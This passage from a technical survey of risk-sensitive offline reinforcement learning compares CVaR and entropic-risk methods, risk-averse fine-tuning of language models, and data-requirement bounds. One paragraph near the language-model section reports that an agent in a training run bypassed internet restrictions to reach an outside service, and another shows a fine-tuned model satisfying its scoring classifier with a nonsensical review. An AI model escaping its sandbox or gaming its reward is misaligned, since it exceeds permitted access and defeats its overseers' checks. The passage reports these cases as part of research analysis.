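Putting more weight on CVaR generally improved the worst quarters but lowered the average, so one dataset produced policies for investors with different attitudes to risk. When the results are converted back into returns, the worst fifth of quarters lost about 7.7% on average with TD3+BC and about 4.4% with the CVaR-only policy. Training for CVaR alone was very unstable, but putting 20% of the weight on the mean gave a CVaR that was almost as good and varied much less between runs.

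The journal version of March 2026 adds a comparison with the equal split, which requires no learning. The equal split had a better CVaR than every trained policy and a better mean than the two most cautious ones. Moghimi and Ku explain that the agent that collected the data traded aggressively, so the data contain no similarly diversified portfolios for an offline algorithm to learn from. That is plausible, but they do not report how the recorded portfolios were distributed, and the TD3 agent's early exploration could have included some diversified ones.

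### HIV treatment and robots

The HIV data come from the 1R2R experiments, and the robot data are the medium-quality D4RL datasets with O-RAAC's random penalties. The static and step-wise methods all optimised a mixture of the mean and CVaR, with a weight on the mean of 40% for the HIV task and 20% for the robot tasks. The table shows CVaR, at level 0.1 for HIV and 0.2 for the robots, with standard deviations over five runs. IQL is another risk-neutral offline algorithm.

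| Method | Type of risk | HIV | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3BC-SRM | Static | 43.7 ± 1.7 | 38.6 ± 13.1 | 43.4 ± 3.9 | 81.9 ± 4.5 |
| TD3+BC | None | 37.3 ± 2.4 | 43.2 ± 2.6 | 56.6 ± 14.6 | 69.8 ± 20.5 |
| OAC-SRM | Static | 10.3 ± 1.7 | 47.6 ± 16.0 | 42.5 ± 3.5 | 43.1 ± 21.7 |
| AWAC | None | 3.5 ± 0.6 | 36.5 ± 22.8 | 46.4 ± 13.3 | 28.0 ± 12.0 |
| O-RAAC | Step-wise | 1.9 ± 0.6 | 19.2 ± 1.0 | 27.4 ± 2.0 | 6.5 ± 0.6 |
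| CODAC | Step-wise | 10.9 ± 1.0 | 14.2 ± 7.0 | 26.3 ± 5.1 | 3.3 ± 2.7 |
| CQL | None | 35.1 ± 2.4 | 22.0 ± 0.4 | 29.5 ± 30.0 | 52.0 ± 11.8 |
| IQL | None | 19.6 ± 1.5 | 21.4 ± 1.1 | 67.3 ± 3.6 | 3.6 ± 2.5 |

TD3BC-SRM beat O-RAAC and CODAC on all four tasks, but so did TD3+BC, which is risk-neutral, so we can learn little about static risk from these comparisons. Comparing each static algorithm with its own risk-neutral counterpart is more informative.

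On the HIV task, the static objective clearly helped. It raised TD3+BC's CVaR by 6.4 points, nearly five standard errors, and its mean from 71.8 to 76.0. It also raised AWAC's CVaR by 6.8 points and its mean from 46.7 to 52.8. Moghimi and Ku varied $\lambda$ for OAC-SRM and AWAC and found that OAC-SRM scored higher on both measures for values from 0.1 to 5, so its advantage doesn't depend on one particular setting.

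The experiments with TD3BC-SRM compared it only with algorithms that don't learn a model of the environment, so they left out 1R2R. The CVaR of 53.9 published for 1R2R on the HIV data is higher than TD3BC-SRM's 43.7. The two sets of scores may not be fully comparable, since CODAC scored 26.7 in the 1R2R experiments and 10.9 in the TD3BC-SRM experiments. Still, there is no evidence that the static method is the best available for this task.

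The robot results are much less clear. Adding the static objective raised the CVaR in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the other three, and none of the differences reached two standard errors. On Hopper, both static versions scored below their risk-neutral counterparts, and risk-neutral IQL had the best CVaR. Moghimi and Ku acknowledge that part of their lead over O-RAAC and CODAC on the robots may come from the underlying algorithms. Like Ma and colleagues, they suspect that estimates are noisy for the lowest quantiles, where the critic has fewer samples.

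## Risk-averse training of language models from fresh and stored data

Developers often use reinforcement learning to improve language models' answers. Preventing rare harmful answers can matter more than slightly improving the average answer, so researchers have adapted risk-averse methods to these models. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that guards against bad text by having the model write new text for every update and concentrating on the lowest-scoring part. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a stored set of human preferences instead and guards against large changes to the original model.

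### Writing as an episode

An episode starts with a prompt. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The episode ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Adding a given token to a given state always leads to the same new state, so the only randomness comes from the choice of prompt and the model's random choice of tokens.

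The usual risk-neutral method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the same language model before this stage of training, helps keep the text fluent.

### Training on the worst completions

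Chaudhary and colleagues call their method risk-averse RLHF, or RA-RLHF. Its reward model is an existing classifier that scores how positive or non-toxic a text is. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, but the current model writes every completion. The algorithm ranks a batch of completions by return, keeps the lowest-scoring set $B_0$, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\in B_0}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(r_t-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t|s_t)}\right)\right]$$

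The reward $r_t$ is zero until the last token, when the classifier scores the text. The logarithm compares each token's probability under the current model $\pi_\theta$ with its probability under the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty. With $\beta=0.2$, raising a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4 adds a penalty of about 0.28 each time the model generates that token.

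The risk measure is meant to be the static CVaR of this return. Like Greenberg and colleagues, Chaudhary and colleagues introduce it gradually. For the first 30 updates, the algorithm uses all 128 completions in a batch. The number then falls steadily until 95% of the way through training, to 52 for film reviews and 26 for toxic comments. The corresponding risk levels, 0.4 and 0.2, are mild for a method aimed at rare events.

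The CVaR policy gradient makes every completion it keeps less likely. RA-RLHF uses PPO, which compares each kept completion with a critic's prediction and can make the better ones more likely. This lets the model learn from partial successes, but the update no longer follows the CVaR gradient exactly. Chaudhary and colleagues present the method as empirical and give no convergence proof.

### Hard prompts and unlucky completions

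RA-RLHF draws one completion per prompt and ranks completions across the whole batch, so a completion can rank low because its prompt is hard rather than because the answer is bad. Suppose 10% of prompts are hostile. The model scores 1 with probability 0.95 and −4 with probability 0.05 on hostile prompts, and always scores 3 on the others.

At level 0.1, the worst tenth of completions consists of all the replies to hostile prompts, which have an average score of 0.75. Suppose an update raises the usual score on hostile prompts to 2 but doubles the chance of a −4. The average for hostile prompts rises to 1.4, so the batch-wide CVaR improves even though terrible replies are twice as common. As with the bad start in the gambling example, everything that follows a hostile prompt is in the tail, so the objective is risk-neutral over those replies.

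*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by computing a separate CVaR for each prompt and averaging the results. In the example, the CVaR for hostile prompts falls from −1.5 to −4, so this objective rejects the update. The paper describes RA-RLHF as having the same objective, but RA-RLHF's published algorithm ranks completions from different prompts together.

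Their method also lets the user choose the risk level when running the model. During training, the algorithm draws a level $\alpha$ for each prompt, has the model write several completions, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\alpha}\left[\eta(x,\alpha)-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\max(\eta(x,\alpha)-G(x,y),\,0)\big]\right]$$

Here $G$ is the reward minus the drift penalty, and $\eta$ is a threshold that a second network predicts for each prompt and level. This is the OCE formula for CVaR with $b=\eta$. Training lowers the threshold if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the completions fall below it, and raises it if fewer do.

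Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. They tested it on models ranging from 70 million parameters (Pythia-70M) to 8 billion (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). They report that one model performed nearly as well as models trained separately for each risk level. Feeding the risk level into the model's parameters worked more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

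Other recent work changes the risk criterion. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) requires the new model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This limits every spectral risk measure, but the limits are loose if the reference model is too likely to cause severe harm. *RVPO* (2026) uses variance regularisation.

### Results on reviews and toxic comments

Chaudhary and colleagues tested RA-RLHF on three tasks. In one, the model had to finish IMDB film reviews positively. In the other two, it had to continue Wikipedia comments from the Jigsaw dataset and web text from RealToxicityPrompts without toxic language. The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model with 117 million parameters. The table shows average scores on the hardest prompts, with standard deviations over three training runs. Higher scores are better.

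| Method | IMDB | Jigsaw | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 |
| GPT-2 after supervised training | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 |
| Quark | −2.01 | 1.52 | 2.59 |
| RLHF | −1.16 ± 0.37 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.56 ± 0.08 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 ± 0.51 | 2.06 ± 0.06 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

RLHF and RA-RLHF both started from supervised training on positive or non-toxic text. Quark, an earlier method for unlearning unwanted behaviour, used a larger version of GPT-2. RA-RLHF outperformed RLHF by about two standard errors on IMDB and by at least five on the other tasks. In a single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on IMDB, RA-RLHF scored −1.11 on hard prompts, compared with −1.51 for RLHF.

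Chaudhary and colleagues chose the hard prompts by the prompts' own scores and then averaged over the completions, so these averages are not CVaRs. As in the example with hostile prompts, they can improve while the worst completions become more common.

RA-RLHF also had the better average over all prompts, at 1.24 with GPT-J compared with 1.01 for RLHF. This is odd because RLHF trains for the average. RA-RLHF may have done better because it moved further from the reference model. On IMDB with GPT-2, its perplexity was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for RLHF. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns ordinary text a lower probability. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the increase to more aggressive adjustments. They do not report running RLHF with a weaker drift penalty, which would show how much of the gain came from risk aversion.

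The same classifiers supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so a high test score could mean only that the text satisfies the classifier. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". In the RA-RLHF model's completion, the reviewer calls the acting fantastic and would watch the film over and over. The score rose from −2.99 for the prompt to 0.69 for the completion, but the result is not a sensible review.

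### Learning from stored preferences

Zhang and colleagues build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model and no new text. Each record holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. DPO treats the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, multiplied by $\beta$, as its reward. The difference between the two rewards is

$$u=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}$$

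and DPO minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(u)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. With $\beta=0.1$, making the preferred response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.626.

Zhang and colleagues' version, Ra-DPO, adds a term for drift:

$$-\log\sigma\big(u-\lambda\beta\,[D(y_l)-D(y_w)]\big),\qquad D(y)=\sum_t\Phi_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(z|x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

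At each point in a stored response, the algorithm measures how much less likely each possible next token $z$ has become. The risk measure $\Phi$, either CVaR or entropic risk, summarises these changes, and $D$ is the sum of the results over the response. In the first version of Ra-DPO, $\lambda$ is 1, and the model can lower the loss by drifting further on preferred responses. The second version removes this incentive by treating $D(y_w)$ as a constant, and it allows other values of $\lambda$.

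Suppose the reference model would continue a rejected response with an insult 10% of the time and with a polite word otherwise, and training reduces the probability of the insult to 1%. The logarithm of the reference model's probability divided by the trained model's is 2.30 for the insult and −0.10 for the polite word. Its mean over the reference model's choices is only 0.14, but its average over the most affected 5% of them is 2.30. Ra-DPO with CVaR at the 5% level therefore penalises this change far more than a method that uses the mean, although the change is an improvement. Only the preference term $u$ can favour dropping the insult.

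Zhang and colleagues intend the drift term to protect the model's existing reasoning abilities. They acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not fully address toxicity or harmful content, and suggest combining it with methods that model harm separately.

Their derivation starts from a dynamic risk measure on rewards. One step moves a minus sign inside $\Phi$, which for CVaR is valid only if $\Phi$ changes from an average of the lowest values to an average of the highest. The same step also moves $\beta$ outside $\Phi$, which is valid for CVaR but not for entropic risk.

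Preferences between whole responses may also provide too little information about dynamic risk. *RA-PbRL* (2024) constructs two policies that have different dynamic CVaRs but the same distribution of total reward, so people comparing their results would have no reason to prefer either.

### Tests of Ra-DPO

Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews, and trained two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's HH dataset. HH contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending with a preferred and a rejected response. One of their measures is reward accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher DPO reward. They report that Ra-DPO usually matched or exceeded TDPO, a similar method that averages drift over tokens, while drifting less. In a test with three training runs on HH, Ra-DPO's accuracy was only comparable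 to TDPO's but varied less.

They also compared the HH-trained models' answers with those of a fixed opponent on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. After a correction for answer length, the second version of Ra-DPO won 55.7% of the time, the corresponding version of TDPO 52.2%, and DPO 44.7%. The paper names both a GPT-4 model and a 12-billion-parameter Pythia assistant as the opponent. It was more likely the Pythia assistant, since models this small would be unlikely to beat GPT-4 half the time.

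None of these measures shows how bad the worst answers are. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), which also learns from stored preferences, reduces the influence of "high-risk" tokens in rejected responses. Its risk scores are likewise meant to stabilize training and do not measure the tail of the return.

### What fresh samples add

Fresh samples let the algorithm score the model's current mistakes. Suppose a medical chatbot learns from stored preferences to stop insulting patients but begins to recommend dangerous doses. If no stored response contains such a dose, no preference label penalizes it. Ra-DPO's drift term offers only limited help, because it covers possible next tokens only after passages in the stored responses. With fresh sampling, these recommendations would appear in new batches, and a good reward model would give them low scores.

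The mistake still has to be common enough to appear during training. RA-RLHF's training on IMDB used 194 batches of 128 completions, or about 25,000. If a failure occurs at a constant rate of once in 100,000 completions, a run of that size has about a 78% chance of never producing it. A stored dataset may cover such a failure better if people deliberately collected examples of it.

Fresh text also comes without new human judgements. The reward model that scores it learned from older text and may be wrong about new kinds of completion, just as an offline critic may be wrong about unfamiliar actions. Generating more text gives the language model more opportunities to exploit those errors.

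The published experiments do not settle whether fresh or stored data works better. Zhang and colleagues discuss RA-RLHF but do not include it among their baselines, and the two papers use different models and measures.

### When a bad sample can do harm

A robot that falls during training may break something, but a toxic completion that is scored by a classifier and then deleted harms nobody. Avoiding danger early in training is therefore a much weaker reason to use stored data for ordinary text generation. RA-RLHF even needs bad completions, because it learns from them. Starting risk-neutral would be dangerous on a real vehicle, but here it has little downside beyond the computing time. The main advantage of stored preferences in this setting is that they avoid the work of generating and scoring new text.

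The same argument applies when a language model can use tools during training, because its actions may then reach beyond the training system. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported in September 2026 that an agent in an OpenAI training run reached an outside service even though, according to the company, the reward signal already penalised such behaviour. A penalty can make an action less likely in later episodes, but it cannot undo the action that triggered it. Such training therefore needs external limits on what the model can reach, as a robot needs limits on how it can move.

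## How much data risk-sensitive offline learning needs

Theorists study data needs by proving bounds, because an experiment on one dataset doesn't show how many records a method would need on another problem. An upper bound gives a number of records that is enough for a particular algorithm on every problem of a certain size. A lower bound gives a number that is too small for any algorithm on at least one such problem. For entropic risk, both bounds grow exponentially with risk aversion, so no algorithm can avoid needing the extra data in the worst case. For CVaR, the upper bound also grows, but the lower bound published with it is zero at any level a cautious user would choose.

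### Pessimistic value iteration

Most of these bounds concern pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm for problems with few enough states and actions to count. It works backwards from the last step of the episode:

1. For each state and action, count the records $N$ and estimate the probability of each next state by its share of them.
2. Add the recorded reward to the risk-adjusted value of the next state, using the estimated probabilities.
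3. Subtract a penalty that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. If the result is below the lowest possible return, raise it to that return.
4. Choose the action with the highest penalised score, take that score as the value of the state, and move to the step before.

If the penalties are large enough, every score is very likely at or below its true value, so the learned policy does at least as well as the algorithm predicts. It may still do worse than the best policy if the algorithm scores the best policy's actions too low. That shortfall depends only on the penalties for those actions, so the data need to cover what the best policy does but not every alternative. CODAC's theorem shows only that the predictions are not too high.

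### The dynamic and static versions

Wang and colleagues developed a dynamic and a static version for any OCE risk measure. They scale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps. At step $h$ the dynamic version subtracts

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}}+\big[u(H-h)-u(h-H)\big]\sqrt{\frac{2\log(SAHK/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $K$ is the number of recorded episodes and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The square bracket is the range of the utility function over the possible gaps between two returns. It equals $2(H-h)$ for the mean and $(H-h)/\alpha$ for CVaR, so the penalty for CVaR at level 0.1 is about five times the penalty for the mean.

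Suppose the van's records contain 10,000 slow trips and 20 fast trips without a crash. The ensemble members in 1R2R and MR-IQN could all predict that the fast road is safe, but the penalty here depends on the number of fast trips, which is only 20. With CVaR at level 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty on the fast road is more than 6,000 points, which lowers its score to the minimum of −400. The slow road scores about −224, so the algorithm chooses it.

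That is the right choice, but −224 is a very low score for a road that always returns 60. Bringing the score within 10 points of 60 would take about 12 million slow trips. The penalty depends on the number of trips and the range of possible returns, and it doesn't shrink when every slow trip has the same result.

The static version subtracts each reward from the budget $b$ in its extended state, and an episode that ends with budget $b$ gets the utility $u(-b)$. The algorithm then works backwards with ordinary averages and finally picks the starting budget with the best total. Its penalty is

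$$2HL_u\sqrt{\frac{2\log(SAHK/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $L_u$ is the steepest slope of the utility function between $-H$ and $H$.

$N$ counts visits to a state and action, whatever the budget level. In the earlier gambling example, a record of someone gambling after a good start also shows how the gamble might turn out after a bad start. This is because the budget changes how much each result matters without changing its probability. Remembering past rewards therefore doesn't divide the data into smaller groups.

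A computer has to use a finite grid of budgets. If the grid points are $\varsigma$ apart, the grid adds at most $(1+L_u)\varsigma$ to the shortfall, provided the best budget on the grid is close to the best one overall. For CVaR at level 0.1, a spacing of 0.01 adds at most 0.11. A finer grid takes more computing time but no more data.

### What the upper bounds depend on

For the static version, Wang and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the best policy is, apart from logarithmic factors and the error from the grid, at most of order

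$$H^2L_u\sqrt{\frac{C^*S}{K}}$$

The bound for the dynamic version has the same form, but with $H^2L_u$ replaced by the sum of $1+u(H-h)-u(h-H)$ over steps $h$. In both cases, halving the bound on the shortfall takes four times as many episodes, and doubling the number of states doubles the episodes needed.

$C^*$ is the concentrability coefficient, the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes an action in a state to how often that state and action appear together in the records. If the slow road is best and makes up a tenth of the records, $C^*$ is 10. If the records contain no slow trips, $C^*$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

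The static proof makes a small error by assuming that the best policy uses one action per state. The best static policy may gamble or refuse in the same state, depending on the budget. Correcting this could multiply the required number of episodes by up to the number of actions.

Risk aversion enters through $L_u$. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with its square, as this table shows for ten-step episodes:

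| Measure | Formula for $L_u$ | $L_u$ | Episodes, relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean minus $c$ times variance, $c=0.1$ | $1+2cH$ | 3 | 9 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | $1/\alpha$ | 10 | 100 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.01$ | $1/\alpha$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| Entropic risk, $\beta=0.5$ | $e^{\beta H}$ | 148 | about 22,000 |

The guarantee for CVaR at level 0.1 can require 100 times as many episodes as the guarantee for the mean. The dynamic bound gives a factor of about 25 with the utility's range instead of its steepest slope. The proofs show that this many episodes are enough, but the algorithm may need far fewer.

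Risk aversion also changes which policy is best, and so changes $C^*$. If 90% of the van's records are slow trips, $C^*$ is 10 for the mean, which favours the fast road, but only 1.1 for CVaR at level 0.1, because the slow road is then best and most of the records cover it. This reduces the factor of 100 to about 11.

### Where the dynamic bound fails

The proof for the dynamic version contains a more serious error. One step uses the claim that the difference between two OCE scores never exceeds the difference between the two means, which is false for CVaR. For example, a gamble that returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise has a mean 0.1 lower than that of a certain return of 1, but its CVaR at level 0.1 is lower by 1.

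The error affects the result as well as the proof. Suppose an episode begins with 20 steps, each with a 10% chance of bad luck, and any lucky step leads to a safe state that eventually gives a reward of 1. If all 20 steps are unlucky, the agent must choose between two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and the people who collected the data pressed each equally often.

Dynamic CVaR at level 0.1 gives all the weight to the unlucky branch at every step, so the episode's score is 1 if the agent would press the right button and 0 if it would press the wrong one. The chance of reaching the buttons is $10^{-20}$. Even a trillion recorded episodes would almost certainly not include one that reaches them, and without one, no algorithm could do better than guess. Yet with the constants from the proof, the published bound limits the shortfall to about 0.07 with 95% confidence.

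A correct bound would have to let an error grow by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$ at each time step, so the data needed for dynamic CVaR can grow exponentially with episode length. The proof of the static bound doesn't use the faulty step, and in the same example the wrong button lowers static CVaR by at most $10^{-19}$.

### A lower bound that vanishes for CVaR

Wang and colleagues also give a lower bound for both versions. On some problem, every algorithm has a shortfall of at least the order of

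$$\big[u(\rho H-b)-u(-b)\big]\sqrt{\frac{C^*SH}{K}}$$

Here $\rho$ is a chosen fraction of the episode, and $b$ is the value between 0 and $\rho H$ that maximises

$$b+\frac{1}{2H}\,u(\rho H-b)+\left(1-\frac{1}{2H}\right)u(-b)$$

For the mean, the square bracket equals $\rho H$, so the lower bound depends on coverage, states and episodes in the same way as the upper bound. The two bounds differ by a factor of about $\sqrt H$ in the shortfall, or $H$ in the number of episodes.

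For CVaR, the expression to maximise becomes

$$b\left[1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\left(1-\frac{1}{2H}\right)\right]$$

This decreases with $b$ whenever $\alpha$ is below $1-1/(2H)$, so the best $b$ is then 0. That threshold is 0.75 for two-step episodes and higher for longer ones. The CVaR utility is zero for every non-negative number, so the square bracket, $u(\rho H)-u(0)$, is zero for every $\rho$. Adapting $\rho$ to the risk measure, as Wang and colleagues suggest, therefore does not change the result. Their appendix fixes the probability at $1/(2H)$, so it does not avoid the problem either.

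The lower bound is zero because of the hard problems used in the proof. In these problems, the agent earns a reward only if it reaches a good state, and under every policy it fails to reach one in at least a quarter of episodes. The worst tenth of episodes therefore always return nothing. Every policy has a CVaR of zero at level 0.1, so no algorithm can do worse than the best policy. An informative lower bound would need problems where failures are rare enough for the agent's choices to affect the worst tenth of episodes.

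### How much more data CVaR may really need

Estimating the fast road's mean return with a standard error of 10 points takes about 120 trips. Estimating its CVaR at level 0.1 equally precisely takes about 12,000 trips, 100 times as many, because an error in the crash probability affects the CVaR ten times as much as it affects the mean.

The upper bound's factor of $1/\alpha^2$ is too pessimistic as a comparison of worst cases. The mean is hardest to estimate when good and bad outcomes are equally likely, whereas CVaR is hardest to estimate when the bad outcome has a probability close to $\alpha$. For two such gambles with the same range of returns, CVaR needs about $4(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times as many trips as the mean. That is 36 times as many at level 0.1 and about 400 times as many at level 0.01, compared with the bound's 10,000 at level 0.01. The number of trips CVaR needs therefore seems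 to grow in proportion to $1/\alpha$, at least for a single step.

Choosing the better road can also take less data than estimating its score. The roads differ by only 15 points in the mean but by 210 points in CVaR. The learner needs about 210 fast trips for the difference in means to be twice its standard error, and about 110 for the difference in CVaR. Risk aversion can make the difference between two policies larger, which a bound for a fixed accuracy doesn't reflect.

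### Why entropic risk can need exponentially more data

The exponential factor in Wang and colleagues' lower bound comes from the utility $(e^{\beta t}-1)/\beta$, which is convex and therefore describes a risk-seeking agent. With the concave utility of a risk-averse agent, the factor is at most $4/(3\beta)$, so it shrinks as risk aversion grows. The bound therefore doesn't show that risk-averse entropic learning is hard.

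Still, there is good reason to expect the amount of data needed to grow exponentially. Let $x$ be $\beta$ times the largest possible return. An outcome with a return of zero has $e^x$ times the weight of the best outcome, so at $x=10$ a total failure with a probability of one in 22,000 contributes as much to the risk measure as all the successes together. The possibility of this failure lowers the score by about 7% of the largest return but hardly changes the mean. A dataset needs about 22,000 records of the action to include one such failure on average.

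*Pessimism Meets Risk* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) studies entropic risk in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features of each state and action. The algorithm can then learn about one state from records of others with similar features.

For entropic risk without discounting, the static and dynamic objectives are the same. Three independent runs of the fast road score about −337 at $\beta=0.01$ either way. The objective therefore has a step-by-step equation in the ordinary state:

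$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta V(s')}\right]$$

Estimating errors in this form can introduce an extra factor of $e^{\beta H^2}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and ten steps, that is about 22,000. Zhang and colleagues avoid it by removing the logarithm:

$$e^{-\beta Q(s,a)}=e^{-\beta r(s,a)}\,\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta V(s')}\right]$$

The right-hand side is now an ordinary average, which linear regression can estimate. Shifting and rescaling the quantity being averaged gives $e^{\beta H}(1-e^{-\beta V})$, which lies between 0 and $e^{\beta H}-1$. This puts the errors from all steps on the same scale.

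The resulting bound on the shortfall contains the factor $(e^{\beta H}-1)/\beta$ and grows in proportion to $d$. It grows only with $\sqrt d$ if the records cover every direction in the space of features. In a problem with a table of states, this would mean that the behaviour policy sometimes takes each action in each state, which is a much stronger requirement than covering the best policy. Under the same condition, a second algorithm improves the bound further by estimating how much the exponential values vary and giving less weight to noisy records.

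### Bounds for discounted problems

*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) analyses problems that continue indefinitely with a discount factor $\gamma$. If each reward is at most 1, the largest possible return is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $x=\beta/(1-\gamma)$. The paper applies entropic risk recursively, with the same $\beta$ at every step. With discounting, this differs from the static objective, under which the agent's risk aversion would fade over the episode.

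Their algorithm, ERM-VI-LCB, is another form of pessimistic value iteration. It repeats the backward update until the values settle, and its penalty depends on how much $e^{-\beta V}$ can vary, not just on its range. Upper and lower bounds on the number of recorded transitions both contain the factor

$$\frac{e^x+e^{-x}-2}{\beta^2}$$

The numerator is four times the largest possible ratio of the variance of $e^{-\beta V}$ to its squared mean. As risk aversion goes to zero, the whole factor approaches $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and the lower bound matches the known data requirement for the mean return.

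The table shows how the data requirements grow relative to that limit. The figures for Zhang and colleagues, and for Wang and colleagues' general bound, are the squares of the factors in the shortfall, with $x=\beta H$.

| $x$ | Bahrami and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, first algorithm | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 870 | 22,000 |
| 10 | 220 | 4.9 million | 490 million |

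The settings differ, so the table compares only the effect of risk aversion. Mild aversion increases the amount of data needed very little in the sharpest bound. Much of the growth in the other columns comes from cruder estimates of the error, since the data requirement in Bahrami and colleagues' bound grows roughly like $e^x$ and the others grow roughly like $e^{2x}$.

The lower bound shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable, for risk-seeking agents too. An earlier lower bound, for the easier setting where the learner can request a sample of any state and action, contained the factor $e^x-3$, so it gave no information for $x$ below about 1.1. Bahrami and colleagues point out that their reasoning fixes this flaw. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) studies the same easier setting for entropic risk, and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement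 Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the analysis of discounted problems to OCE measures. Neither setting has the offline problem of actions missing from the data.

### The gap between the bounds

Bahrami and colleagues' upper bound on the number of transitions is, for small errors $\varepsilon$,

$$\frac{S\,C}{d_{\min}(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{e^x+e^{-x}-2}{\beta^2}$$

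apart from constants and logarithms. The lower bound is smaller by a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)d_{\min})$.

$C$ is a clipped concentrability coefficient. It is based on the ratio of the best policy's share of visits to a state to that state's share of the data, but caps the policy's share at $1/S$, where $S$ is the number of states. If there are 100 states and the best policy spends half its time in one that makes up 5% of the records, the ordinary ratio is $0.5/0.05 = 10$, while the clipped ratio is $0.01/0.05 = 0.2$. The lower value reflects that 5% of a large dataset is still plenty of data about one state.

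The problem is $d_{\min}$, the share of time the best policy spends in its least visited state. It is at most $1/S$, so with 100 states and $\gamma=0.99$ the gap is at least a factor of 10,000. If the best policy never visits some state, $d_{\min}$ is zero and the upper bound is infinite, even if that state doesn't matter.

$d_{\min}$ appears in the bound because the proof limits the largest error in any state. An error in a rarely visited state has little effect on the mean, so a proof for the mean can weight errors by how often the policy visits each state. A recursive risk measure may give a rare state much more weight, as the two-button example shows for CVaR. Bahrami and colleagues do not assume that rare states matter little, but their bound must therefore allow for any rare state being crucial. They leave removing $d_{\min}$ as an open problem.

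The constants widen the gap. With 100 states that the best policy visits equally often, two actions, $\gamma=0.9$, $\beta=1$, $C=2$ and an error of 0.003, the lower bound is about 4 million transitions, and the upper bound, for a 90% chance of success, is about $2\times10^{23}$. The bounds are useful for showing how the requirement changes with each quantity, but not for deciding how many records to collect.

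Bahrami and colleagues describe their upper bound as the first for this offline setting, but they also discuss an earlier one for risk-averse agents. It belongs to robust fitted-Z iteration (RFZI), which uses another form of entropic risk:

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z)=\min_{Q}\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]+\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\right\}$$

As in the dual form of CVaR, an adversary replaces the true distribution $P$ with a worse one, $Q$. The size of the change has no fixed limit, but it incurs a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For the fast road at $\beta=0.01$, the adversary raises the crash probability from 5% to 89%. The mean falls to −343, and adding the penalty of 231 gives a score of −112. Learning with entropic risk is therefore equivalent to learning a policy that is robust to changes in the environment.

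Translated to a table of states, the RFZI bound is

$$\frac{S\,C_{\mathrm{all}}^2\,e^{2x}}{(1-\gamma)^4\beta^2\varepsilon^2}$$

At $x=10$, the exponential term in the RFZI bound is about 22,000 times as large as the one in Bahrami and colleagues' bound. $C_{\mathrm{all}}$ also requires the records to cover what any policy might do in a range of altered environments, which is a much stronger condition than covering the best policy in the true environment. But the RFZI bound doesn't contain $d_{\min}$ and allows function approximation, so it could still be the better guarantee when the best policy rarely visits some states and the records are very broad.

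### From tables to neural networks

None of these theorems covers the neural-network methods described earlier. A simulated robot's joint angles and speeds almost never repeat exactly, so nearly every recorded state and action would have a count of one. An algorithm that relied on counts would give almost every state and action the lowest possible score.

Linear models replace the count with a measure of how well the records cover an action's features. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use a penalty proportional to

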